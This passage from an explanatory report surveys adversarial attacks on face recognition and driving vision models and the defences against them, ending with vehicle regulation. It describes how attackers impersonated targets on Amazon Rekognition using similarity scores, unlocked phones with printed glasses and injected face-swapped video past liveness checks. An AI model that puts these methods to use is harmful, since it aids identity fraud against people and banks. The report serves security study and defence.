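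| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50, trained on real faces | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

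The paint worked far less well on real faces than in simulation, though it clearly worked better than a random pattern. It roughly halved FaceNet's accuracy but gave little protection against the stronger models. All three transformers, a newer type of network that includes TransFace and EdgeFace, stayed above 90% accuracy. If someone were photographed several times, these models would probably recognise them at least once.

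The test may underestimate how well the paint protects someone in a large search. The photographs were sharp, well lit and taken on the same day, and the models only had to tell 20 people apart. In a database of millions, a painted face could be mistaken for many more people, which may also help explain why GaP did better against ArcFace. Several volunteers said their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. But phones use a strict threshold to keep strangers out, while an investigator can accept weaker matches and check them by eye.

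Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use the paint too, but consider this a minor concern because covering the face is simpler and hides more. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive and don't claim that it makes anyone anonymous.

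## Do they defeat face recognition services in use?

Amazon Rekognition is a face recognition service that other organisations build into their products. It compares two photographs and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the customer sets the threshold for a match. The default is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) generated faces that Rekognition matched to a chosen person 92.8% of the time at a threshold of 99.

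They did this without a photograph of that person. For each target, they submitted 100 images for Rekognition to compare with the photograph on file, and used the scores it returned. The 92.8% is for photographs from LFW, the collection that Song and colleagues also used. On two harder collections, the generated faces passed 95.2% and 96.9% of the time. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier attack with 100 scores per target, it succeeded on LFW only 0.3% of the time at a threshold of 99 and 21% at the default.

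### What a score gives away

Each score shows roughly how close the submitted face is to the one on file. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If its similarity to (1, 0) is 0.6, it must be either (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8), and a similarity of 0.8 to (0, 1) shows that it is the first. Real embeddings often have 512 numbers, so 100 scores leave much of the embedding unknown, but the attacker only needs to get close to it. On the open models in the study, a face passed the strictest threshold if its embedding was within 56 to 59 degrees of the target's, whereas two strangers are typically about 90 degrees apart.

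Amazon doesn't publish its model, so an attacker can't compute the embeddings it uses. However, two faces that are close together in one well-trained face recognition model are usually close in another, so an attacker can estimate the target's position in a public model and generate a face that belongs there. In an idealised test, Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model and could turn any embedding into a face without error. Under those conditions, 100 scores were enough for more than 97% of faces to pass the strictest threshold.

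The generated faces hardly resemble the people they match, so the model is clearly wrong. This was less clear with Adv-TGD's reshaped faces.

### Why a low false match rate offers little protection

Kim and colleagues also attacked three open models, each set to a false match rate of one in a million. The attack's success rate was between 32.63% and 89.27% on the LFW face dataset. At that setting, someone who tried photographs of 100 random strangers would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

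The false match rate comes from comparisons between ordinary people who aren't trying to pass as one another. An attacker who can choose the face may therefore succeed more often than that rate, especially one who learns after each attempt how close it came. Similarly, a six-digit code has a million combinations, but anyone could open the lock in fewer than 60 guesses if it showed how many digits were right.

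A stricter threshold can harm genuine users more than attackers. The table compares how often two of the open models accepted the generated faces and a second photograph of the right person, at a false match rate of one in a million.

| Model and photographs | Generated face accepted | Genuine second photograph accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-KPRPE, LFW | 32.6% | 95.4% |
| ViT-KPRPE, front and side views | 37.2% | 53.1% |
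| ViT-KPRPE, different ages | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| TopoFR, LFW | 89.3% | 97.2% |
| TopoFR, front and side views | 93.1% | 60.1% |
| TopoFR, different ages | 93.5% | 58.6% |

In three of the six rows, the model accepted the generated face more often than the genuine photograph. For TopoFR on the two harder collections, the gap is more than 30 percentage points. The generated face is made to match the exact photograph on file, while the real person may have aged or turned their head since it was taken.

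The thresholds behind these figures are uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly drawing 4,096 people from a photo collection and comparing all 8.4 million pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, only about eight of those pairs can pass, so a few mislabelled photographs could distort the result. For ViT-KPRPE, each tenfold cut in the rate raised the threshold by about 0.05, until it reached 0.30 at one in 100,000. The cut to one in a million then raised it to 0.52, probably because some of the eight pairs show the same person under two names. If so, the true threshold is lower, and the attack would do better than reported. At one in 100,000, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against this model on LFW.

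### What stands between the score and the door

Kim and colleagues sent image files directly to Amazon's service. They did not attack a system in use at a bank or an airport. Such a system has a camera and often a liveness check, and it need not show an applicant the score. The experiment therefore shows a serious weakness in the matcher, which is only one component of these systems.

The 100 scores also don't include some preparation. The attacker first needs scores for up to 4,950 pairs of their own images, but can reuse them for every later target. Amazon's fees are about 20 cents for the first attack and 10 cents for each one after that.

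The simplest countermeasure is to hide the scores and return only a yes or no. Kim and colleagues warn that this doesn't stop insiders, such as developers who can see the service's raw responses. Limiting queries could also help. At a threshold of 99, the attack rarely worked with few scores and improved sharply after about 50, so a limit well below 50 queries for each enrolled person should block most attacks of this kind. Software that detects attackers adjusting each query based on the last answer would be less useful, because this attack uses the same images regardless of the answers.

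Developers can also train the matcher to arrange faces differently than public models do. One such model cut the attack's success rate to 0.13% at a false match rate of one in a million. Another, which spread the embeddings more evenly, cut it to 41%. In both tests the attacker kept using the same public model, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. The paper doesn't mention warning Amazon or receiving a reply from the company.

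### Adversarial glasses on phones

In January 2021, RealAI, a Chinese team that grew out of Tsinghua University, used printed glasses to unlock 19 Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands within 15 minutes. One was a flagship model released the month before. Kang (2021) reports in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that the team used a photograph of the target to compute a pattern for the eye region, then printed it and stuck it to a spectacle frame.

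The twentieth phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. It uses infrared light to measure the depth of a face, which printed glasses shouldn't easily imitate, but one phone is too few to show that this is why the attack failed. The team also got past the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the target's name.

The Tsinghua test is the clearest reported case of an adversarial pattern defeating face recognition on consumer products, but it involved only one target. According to 21CTO's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, the team registered the same person's face on all the Android phones, so the 19 successes may show that this person was easy to impersonate. When Sharif and colleagues tried to impersonate 22 people with printed glasses, they failed with ten of them.

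Neither report describes a control in which the glasses carried an ordinary picture of the target's eyes. Xiao and colleagues found that pasting in the target's own eye region worked about as well as an ordinary pixel search, so the optimised pattern may have added little. It would also help to know how many attempts each phone took. When the security company IOActive (2025) tests phones, it calculates a spoof acceptance rate, a measure defined in Android's compatibility rules, so phones can be compared.

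Some face recognition products can be fooled without a special pattern. OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) describes tests of 30 smart lock models by consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. Three locks with face recognition opened when the testers showed them a photograph.

### False video behind the camera

An injection attack avoids the problems of printing and lighting because the false images never pass through a lens. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, describes two demonstrations by Jake Moore, an ESET adviser. In one, Moore put himself on a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's. The recognition system, which British police also use, never flagged him.

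Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* identifies the station as Waterloo and the recognition software as Corsight. eGospodarka's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026) says Moore connected the software to the station's cameras with the operators' consent. Without the face swap, the software had reliably picked him out of the crowd.

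In this test, the matcher correctly raised no alarm, because it received pictures of Tom Cruise, who wasn't on the watchlist. The system was vulnerable because nothing checked whether the video still showed what the camera had recorded. A wanted person couldn't exploit this just by walking through the station. They would need access to the video feed, and with that access they might be able to remove themselves from the video entirely.

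For the second demonstration, Moore opened a bank account for someone who didn't exist. He altered the number and date of birth in a photograph of his own passport, generated a face with free software and fed a video of it into the bank's liveness check. The bank accepted the face as a real person. Moore then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked that method. The document check and the liveness check failed, but again the matcher didn't confuse two people.

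ESET sells security products, and its account describes one success at one unnamed bank, with no count of failed attempts. The demonstrations may be older than the March 2026 talk that made them widely known. National Cyber Security Show's *Facing reality* (2025) announced an April 2025 talk by Moore on a bank bypass and a watchlist test.

SecurityBrief UK reports that a team from the biometrics company iProov fed a live face swap into a simulated sign-up for a financial app, and the liveness check raised no alarm. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its researchers studied 18 software kits that app developers use to add face recognition, and found flaws in 11 that let an attacker bypass the liveness check. About 300 of the more than 18,000 apps they scanned contained at least one of the vulnerable kits. The flaws in the kits were errors in how the software exchanged and checked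 data, so a more robust neural network wouldn't fix them.

### What fraudsters have used

Tax fraudsters in China have used injection. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs on an online black market and used them to fool a government identity check. Biometric Update reports that the group animated the photographs to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. It also says that the Shanghai authorities announced the prosecution of two people. Prompt Risk DB, which reproduces a case record from the US research organisation MITRE, describes a virtual camera app that passed the video to the recognition service.

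MITRE (2023) calls this case an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million. That label could mislead, because the reports describe animated photographs and mention no optimised perturbation. The $77 million also seems to be the face value of the fake invoices, which the South China Morning Post puts at $76.2 million, rather than the tax lost.

Face swaps have a more mixed record. HK01's *警破首宗Deepfake AI「換臉」技術呃貸款 6男女被捕涉款20萬* covers an August 2023 Hong Kong police briefing about a gang that applied for loans with stolen identity cards. The gang used face swaps at least 20 times and succeeded once, for HK$70,000. It also made 70 loan applications without face swaps, and three succeeded, according to South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*. Face swaps therefore gave the gang no clear advantage, with a success rate of about 5% compared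 with 4% without them. Police said this was the first such case they had found.

In August 2026, police in Spain arrested a man they accuse of swapping his face during video identity checks for digital certificates. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports 38 attempts using more than 30 real people's identities. During one check, the face-swapping software lagged for about a second and company staff saw his real face. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that police haven't said how many attempts succeeded.

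Ukrainian investigators describe a more successful scheme, reported in Головне в Україні's *DeepFake-кредити*. A gang laid victims' faces over the organiser's in short videos, which passed banks' automatic photo checks. The gang opened accounts or signed contracts in the names of at least 286 people and borrowed more than 4 million hryvnias in the names of some of them. It already had the victims' banking passwords and authorisation codes, so the face check was the last of several security checks.

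Indian police describe a presentation attack on Aadhaar, India's national identity system. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that a gang in Gujarat used public AI tools to turn photographs into videos of blinking faces, then played them on a screen to the equipment that updates Aadhaar records. After changing the phone number on a victim's record, the gang received the victim's security codes and could apply for loans. But Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that some of the equipment's operators helped for a commission, so it's unclear how well the liveness check would have worked with honest operators.

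The Hong Kong, Spanish, Ukrainian and Indian accounts all come from police or investigators, and no court had tested them when the reports appeared. The case with the strongest legal outcome involved a much simpler disguise. *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, reports that Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey was sentenced to six years and nine months for two pandemic benefit frauds. According to prosecutors, cited in The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*, he wore a large, curly orange wig to get fake driving licences past the checks of the identity company ID.me. If the licences carried his own picture, the face matcher correctly matched two images of the same man, and the document check failed.

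Fraudsters can also trick victims into scanning their own faces, and a liveness check offers little protection against this because the victim really is in front of the camera. In Brazil, federal police are investigating a group that offered people fake gifts or parcels and asked for a photograph and a face scan on delivery. Estado de Minas' *falso brinde vira golpe e vítimas têm carros financiados em seus nomes* (2026) reports that the group used the data to take out four car loans worth about 453,000 reais.

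DOL's *Golpe do sósia usa reconhecimento facial para tentar assumir identidade de vítimas* (2026) describes criminals who use face comparison tools to find people who look like their victims. A news outlet's warning is weaker evidence than a police record, but the method makes sense for the same reason as the attack on Rekognition. A lookalike picked from a large collection is far more likely to pass than the random strangers used to measure the false match rate.

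None of these cases involved an optimised perturbation, a printed mask or a silicone mask. Investigators could miss a faint perturbation, since the stored picture would look like an ordinary selfie. But the fraudsters had little need for one, because bought photographs, face swaps and forged documents sometimes worked. Fraudsters can also avoid face recognition entirely. In an indictment unsealed in November 2026, US prosecutors accuse three men of helping to steal about $129 million by imitating executives' voices and faces on calls. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the calls deceived employees, and the thieves didn't have to pass any biometric check.

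## Can a vision model be made or proved resistant?

Developers can train a model on altered images, filter or check the images it receives, or try to prove that changes below a certain size can't alter its output. Only a proof rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet, but existing proofs work far better against faint changes to an image than against physical objects such as billboards or masks.

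### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct answers, to the training data. In its usual modern form it searches for the weights θ that minimise

the average over training images of max J(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct answer and J the model's error. An attack on the current model finds a perturbation δ that is as harmful as possible within the limit ε, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. This cycle repeats throughout training, which makes training much slower. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, note that the method doesn't protect against kinds of attack that were missing from the training, and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

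In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng and colleagues tested an older, simpler version of adversarial training on driving models. They generated a single batch of altered Udacity pictures, added it to the training set and retrained three steering networks: Epoch, a network designed by NVIDIA, and VGG16, a larger network adapted from image classification. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3 on the scaled range, or 7.5 degrees.

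Training Epoch on pictures from a repeated fast gradient sign attack cut that attack's success rate from 59% to 39%. The other four attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time, and training on pictures from those attacks barely lowered their success rates. Any loss of accuracy was small and varied by network. The NVIDIA-style network's typical error rose from 2.6 degrees to between 2.8 and 2.9, while VGG16's error fell in four of five cases.

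This is a weak test of adversarial training as developers now use it, because the altered pictures stayed the same while the weights changed. Some of the attacks also made large changes to the pictures. AdvGAN could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, or 77 grey levels. Deng and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first. It cut the success rate of the gradient attack on Epoch from about 60% to 10%, but did little against attacks that used a generative network.

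### Filtering and detection

The third defence in that study, feature squeezing, simplifies each picture by either reducing the colour depth to 4 bits or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The network predicts an angle from both the original and the simplified picture, and the software reports an attack if the two angles differ by more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 degrees caught almost every attack but also flagged 40% of ordinary pictures. A threshold of 1.25 degrees caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary pictures, which is about one false alarm a second at 20 frames a second. The researchers didn't test perturbations designed to survive the squeezing.

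The fourth defence watches the car's computer for unusual activity. Attacks that calculated a new perturbation for every frame raised Epoch's graphics memory use by half. Perturbations prepared in advance, which a real intruder would find most practical, left almost no trace.

Filters designed for classifiers can also harm a steering network, because rotating an image of a road changes the correct steering angle, whereas a rotated image of a dog is still labelled a dog. For face recognition, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) divides the defences into robust optimisation, which changes how developers train the model, and preprocessing. It still describes protection as an ongoing challenge.

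Keeping the model secret helped more than most of these defences. Perturbations that Deng and colleagues designed for one steering network succeeded against another only 4% of the time on average, although one combination reached 30%.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification replaces trial attacks with a calculation that covers every permitted input at once. Suppose a tiny steering network receives two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both with brightness 0.5, and computes

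h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), angle = 10 · (h₁ − h₂).

The angle is 10 degrees. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The angle is therefore at least 10 · (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 degrees and at most 10 · (1.2 − 0) = 12 degrees for any attack within the limit.

The bounds are correct but loose, since the angle can't fall below 8 degrees. The calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires two dark pixels, with the highest h₂, which requires a bright x₁. A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the range of x₁. If it checks 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the lower bound rises to 7 degrees in both cases. Better methods, such as CROWN, also enclose each max(0, ·) step between two straight lines, which preserves some of the connection between h₁ and h₂. In a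 large network, the bounds get looser with each layer, and the number of possible splits grows very quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is 94%, but the organisers let each proposer choose problems that fit within a time limit. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to VGG16's 138 million. The three traffic-sign networks had between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most of which were restricted to +1 or −1 to make the networks smaller and simpler.

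None of the problems in the main contest involved a network that steers a car from camera images. The closest was a controller for taxiing aircraft. Its proposers had attached an image generator to it so that the verifier had to handle four input numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Verifiers also contain errors. One of the top four programs gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

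Networks that are easy to verify are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet for image classifiers trained specifically for provable resistance. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on it. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Photographs and largest change per value | Correct without attack | Proved correct under any such attack | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
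|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

### Proofs about steering

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) proposed that a proof about a steering network should show that no change of up to 2 in any pixel value moves the angle out of a permitted range. The network, trained by Pei and colleagues, had more than 80,000 neurons. Tools for such proofs lagged behind those for classifiers. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that α,β-CROWN had to be modified to handle a network with continuous outputs, and that another tool produced only loose bounds.

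Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons of the max(0, ·) type. The largest is about the size of a network of NVIDIA's design. They managed this by asking a narrower question. At each of a series of points along a simulated road, they took one picture in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

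x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then had one unknown number per picture, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. It split the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering change in each. Ghalan and colleagues used the standard formula for sideways drift to calculate that the car could tolerate a steady steering error of up to 0.84 degrees at the front wheels at 20 mph. An error that large would move the car the 0.67 metres to the lane line in 1.85 seconds.

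The calculation revealed a danger that a bound computed only at full strength would have missed. On a city road, a network trained only in clear weather had an average steering error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times the limit at 41% strength. In low sun, its error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at 60%. The network left its lane in both conditions in the simulator, so the driving tests revealed the danger too.

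The results for the network trained in all four conditions are harder to interpret:

| Condition on the city road | Largest drift while driving (limit 2.19 feet) | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.95 feet | Not proved safe |
| Night | 1.00 feet | Not proved safe |
| Low sun | 2.19 feet | Proved safe |

The verifier rejected fog and night because it allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every point on the road. Weather doesn't vary like that, but an intruder who controlled the camera images could vary them that way. A more serious problem is that the car used its entire margin in the only condition that passed. The proof covers only the steering change that the weather causes, not the 1.30 feet that this car drifted in clear conditions. The limit also applies to the average error over a whole lap, so an error of three times the limit on a quarter of the road could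 pass if the error were small elsewhere.

A proof about blended weather pictures does not cover an attacker who can choose every pixel. Ghalan and colleagues chose this kind of proof because the usual alternative, a limit on pixel changes, covers too much. A limit wide enough to include a night scene also includes countless images that no camera could record.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it also works on networks too large for most verifiers. In a forerunner of this method, Cao and Gong sampled random points in a small cube around the image and took a majority vote among the network's answers. The vote cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks from 100% to less than 20% on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. But when the attacker doubled the perturbation, the rate on digits rose to as much as 64%. Cao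 and Gong had no proof of how large a change the vote would withstand.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives such a proof for normally distributed noise. The method adds noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If pA is the share of copies with that label and pB the share with the runner-up, the label can't change for any perturbation with an L2 distance below the certified radius

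R = (σ/2) · (z(pA) − z(pB)).

Here z is the inverse normal distribution function. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still largely overlaps the original cloud, and the proof depends on this overlap. At worst, the winner's share falls to Φ(z(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(z(pB) + r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. These worst-case shares are equal exactly when r = R.

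With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour picture, alters each value by about 1.3 grey levels. The radius exceeds the distance of 0.82 at which every attack on Epoch's direction labels succeeded, so a smoothed network with these values would have resisted all of those attacks.

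Such clear votes are hard to get because the network has to give the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies, and noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. Less noise makes the task easier but shrinks the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and resistance in smoothed models. The guarantee is also statistical, since nobody can run every possible noisy copy. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, the software has to run the network on at least 688 noisy copies of each image, even if all the answers agree. For a camera with 20 frames a second, that is nearly 14,000 runs a second, though the runs are independent and can be split among many processors.

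A steering angle is a number rather than a class, so smoothing can use the median of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the image instead of a majority vote. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) lists a method that certifies object detectors in this way. The median works well because a few extreme outputs can change an average a lot but barely affect the median. After a perturbation of size r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original outputs, Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

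With σ = 0.5, the result is guaranteed to stay between the 46th and 54th percentiles of the angles predicted under noise if the perturbation is 0.05, the median size in Chernikova and colleagues' attack on the steering angle. A perturbation of 0.5 widens that range to the 16th and 84th percentiles. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how much the noise scatters the predicted angles. If the 16th and 84th percentiles are 10 degrees apart, the guarantee still holds but is too loose to keep the car in its lane.

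### Patches and billboards

Almost no visible object would fit within the radius of 1.16. Changing just two colour pixels by half the brightness range gives an L2 distance of 1.22, which exceeds it. Changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 2.4% of the picture, by the same amount gives 17.3. Certifying that distance with the same vote shares would require noise with a standard deviation of more than seven times the full brightness range, which would hide the picture completely.

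Certified patch defences therefore assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change that area in any way. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) applies formal verification to patches and cites two earlier defences, including PatchGuard. PatchGuard uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and it masks suspicious ones.

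PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one hides a patch of the assumed size anywhere in the image. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, the mask that hides a patch restores the correct label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks would hide the patch and restore the correct label. The software therefore looks for a label that stays the same under every second mask. With 36 masks, the proof for a picture requires correct labels under all 630 pairs.

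The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than assumed or if a mask hides the object the classifier must recognise. Both problems are serious on a road. A distant stop sign may be smaller than the mask, and the dirty road patches Sato and colleagues designed were up to 36 metres long. The proof also covers only labels, so a steering network would need a different proof.

### Certificates for faces

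*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that certificates for classifiers don't carry over directly to face recognition. Face recognition systems compare angles between embeddings and have no fixed list of people to vote on, so a useful certificate has to limit how far an attack can turn an embedding.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) provides such a limit for image encoders in general. If Ŝ is the average similarity between the embeddings of clean and noisy copies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then after a perturbation of size ε the cosine similarity to the clean embedding is at least

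2Φ(z(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1.

With Ŝ = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.82, or an angle of 35 degrees. A limit of 35 degrees wouldn't rule out impersonation at the threshold Song and colleagues used, 0.45, which corresponds to 63 degrees. Strangers are typically 90 degrees apart, so an attacker has to turn the embedding by only 27 degrees. Keeping the rotation below that requires an ε under about 0.36, or roughly half a grey level per value on a 112 by 112 photograph.

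Paik and colleagues instead built the limit into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the image by a distance r moves the output by at most r. They proved that this property is enough to certify a face recognition system. The certified radius is proportional to the length of the output vector before the system scales it to length 1. With the same two angles, the radius is 0.45 times that length. Standard training methods gave very small radii, presumably because they reward correct angles but not long vectors. Paik and colleagues proposed a training method that gives larger radii and tested it on proof-of-concept models.

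*RetrievalGuard* (2022) certifies robustness for a related task, finding the closest match in a collection, by smoothing the embedding. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to changes in a face's appearance that should preserve the person's identity. The models resisted the attacks tested, but their certified accuracy was very low. The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool these models, but this doesn't follow, because low certified accuracy may only mean that the proof method is too weak.

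Formal analysis of face recognition is also extremely slow, according to *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025). A certificate concerns small changes to a given photograph, so it doesn't apply to new faces such as those Kim and colleagues generated.

### What a certificate is worth

Supporters of certificates can point to the record of other defences, such as defensive distillation, which looked strong until Carlini and Wagner defeated it every time. A developer who relies on tests alone can never rule out another such attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks, however the attacker searches for them. They also present the argument that partial protection is still an improvement.

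They nevertheless warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They argue in part that the standard certificates cover the wrong changes. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture can alter nearly every pixel value, and so exceed any realistic certified radius, even though the scene looks the same to a person.

Their second objection is that the radius measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, even if the current label is already wrong. If a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit, the software can certify "speed limit" with a large radius. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for all of them. Someone who can see the radii also learns which nearby images aren't worth trying, so Cullen and colleagues want to restrict access to certificates to trusted users.

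For cars and face recognition, the most serious objection is that certificates cover the wrong changes. Pixel certificates suit attacks in which an intruder alters the image data after the camera captures it and wants to stay hidden. They don't cover billboards, road patches, glasses or reshaped faces. Patch certificates come closer to covering such attacks, as long as the patch is no larger than the certificate assumes.

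A certificate also covers only one component. Proving that a detector always finds a stop sign doesn't prove that the car will brake. A car with an uncertified detector may still stop because its tracker retains the sign from earlier frames. In face recognition, a system with a perfectly certified matcher would still need presentation-attack detection to reject a stolen photograph of the right person.

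## What must automated cars pass before they reach the road?

In the European Union, a carmaker can't sell a new model until a national authority has approved it. In the United States, the maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect. An EU authority can therefore ask for a test against evasion attacks before the first sale. In the United States, the maker decides whether to run one unless a standard requires it.

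### Approval and self-certification

Two UN agreements reflect this division. As Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the 1958 Agreement serves countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, produces global technical regulations that bind a country only once it writes them into its own law.

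On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the same rules on automated driving under both agreements, as UN Regulation 185 under the first and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the second. Regulation 185 is not yet in force, though headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could suggest that it is. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports a unanimous vote, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

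The United States voted for the global version but has not made it law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country must first follow its own rule-making process and may decline to adopt the text. The new rule changes that NHTSA (2026) reported to Congress for the second half of 2025 would adapt old standards for lights, wipers, defrosters and gear shifts to cars without manual controls. None would test what a car's cameras recognise. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027.

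China approves cars before sale but does not belong to the 1958 Agreement, so its approvals don't carry over to Europe. It helped write the new UN rules as vice-chair of the responsible working party, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). China's delegate told the working party that its own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

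| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | In force | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, with a driver ready to take over | In force | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance, with the driver responsible throughout | In force | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving, with or without a driver in reserve | Objection period still running | Approval authority |
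| Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same as Regulation 185 | Binding only where national law adopts it | Maker or authority, depending on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in car parks | In force, amended version of March 2026 | Approval authority |

### What the cybersecurity rules say about sensors

According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a vehicle security company, Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the regulation's text from the UN commission UNECE, requires the maker to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity across a model's whole life. The maker must also assess the risks to the particular model, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and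 tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high.

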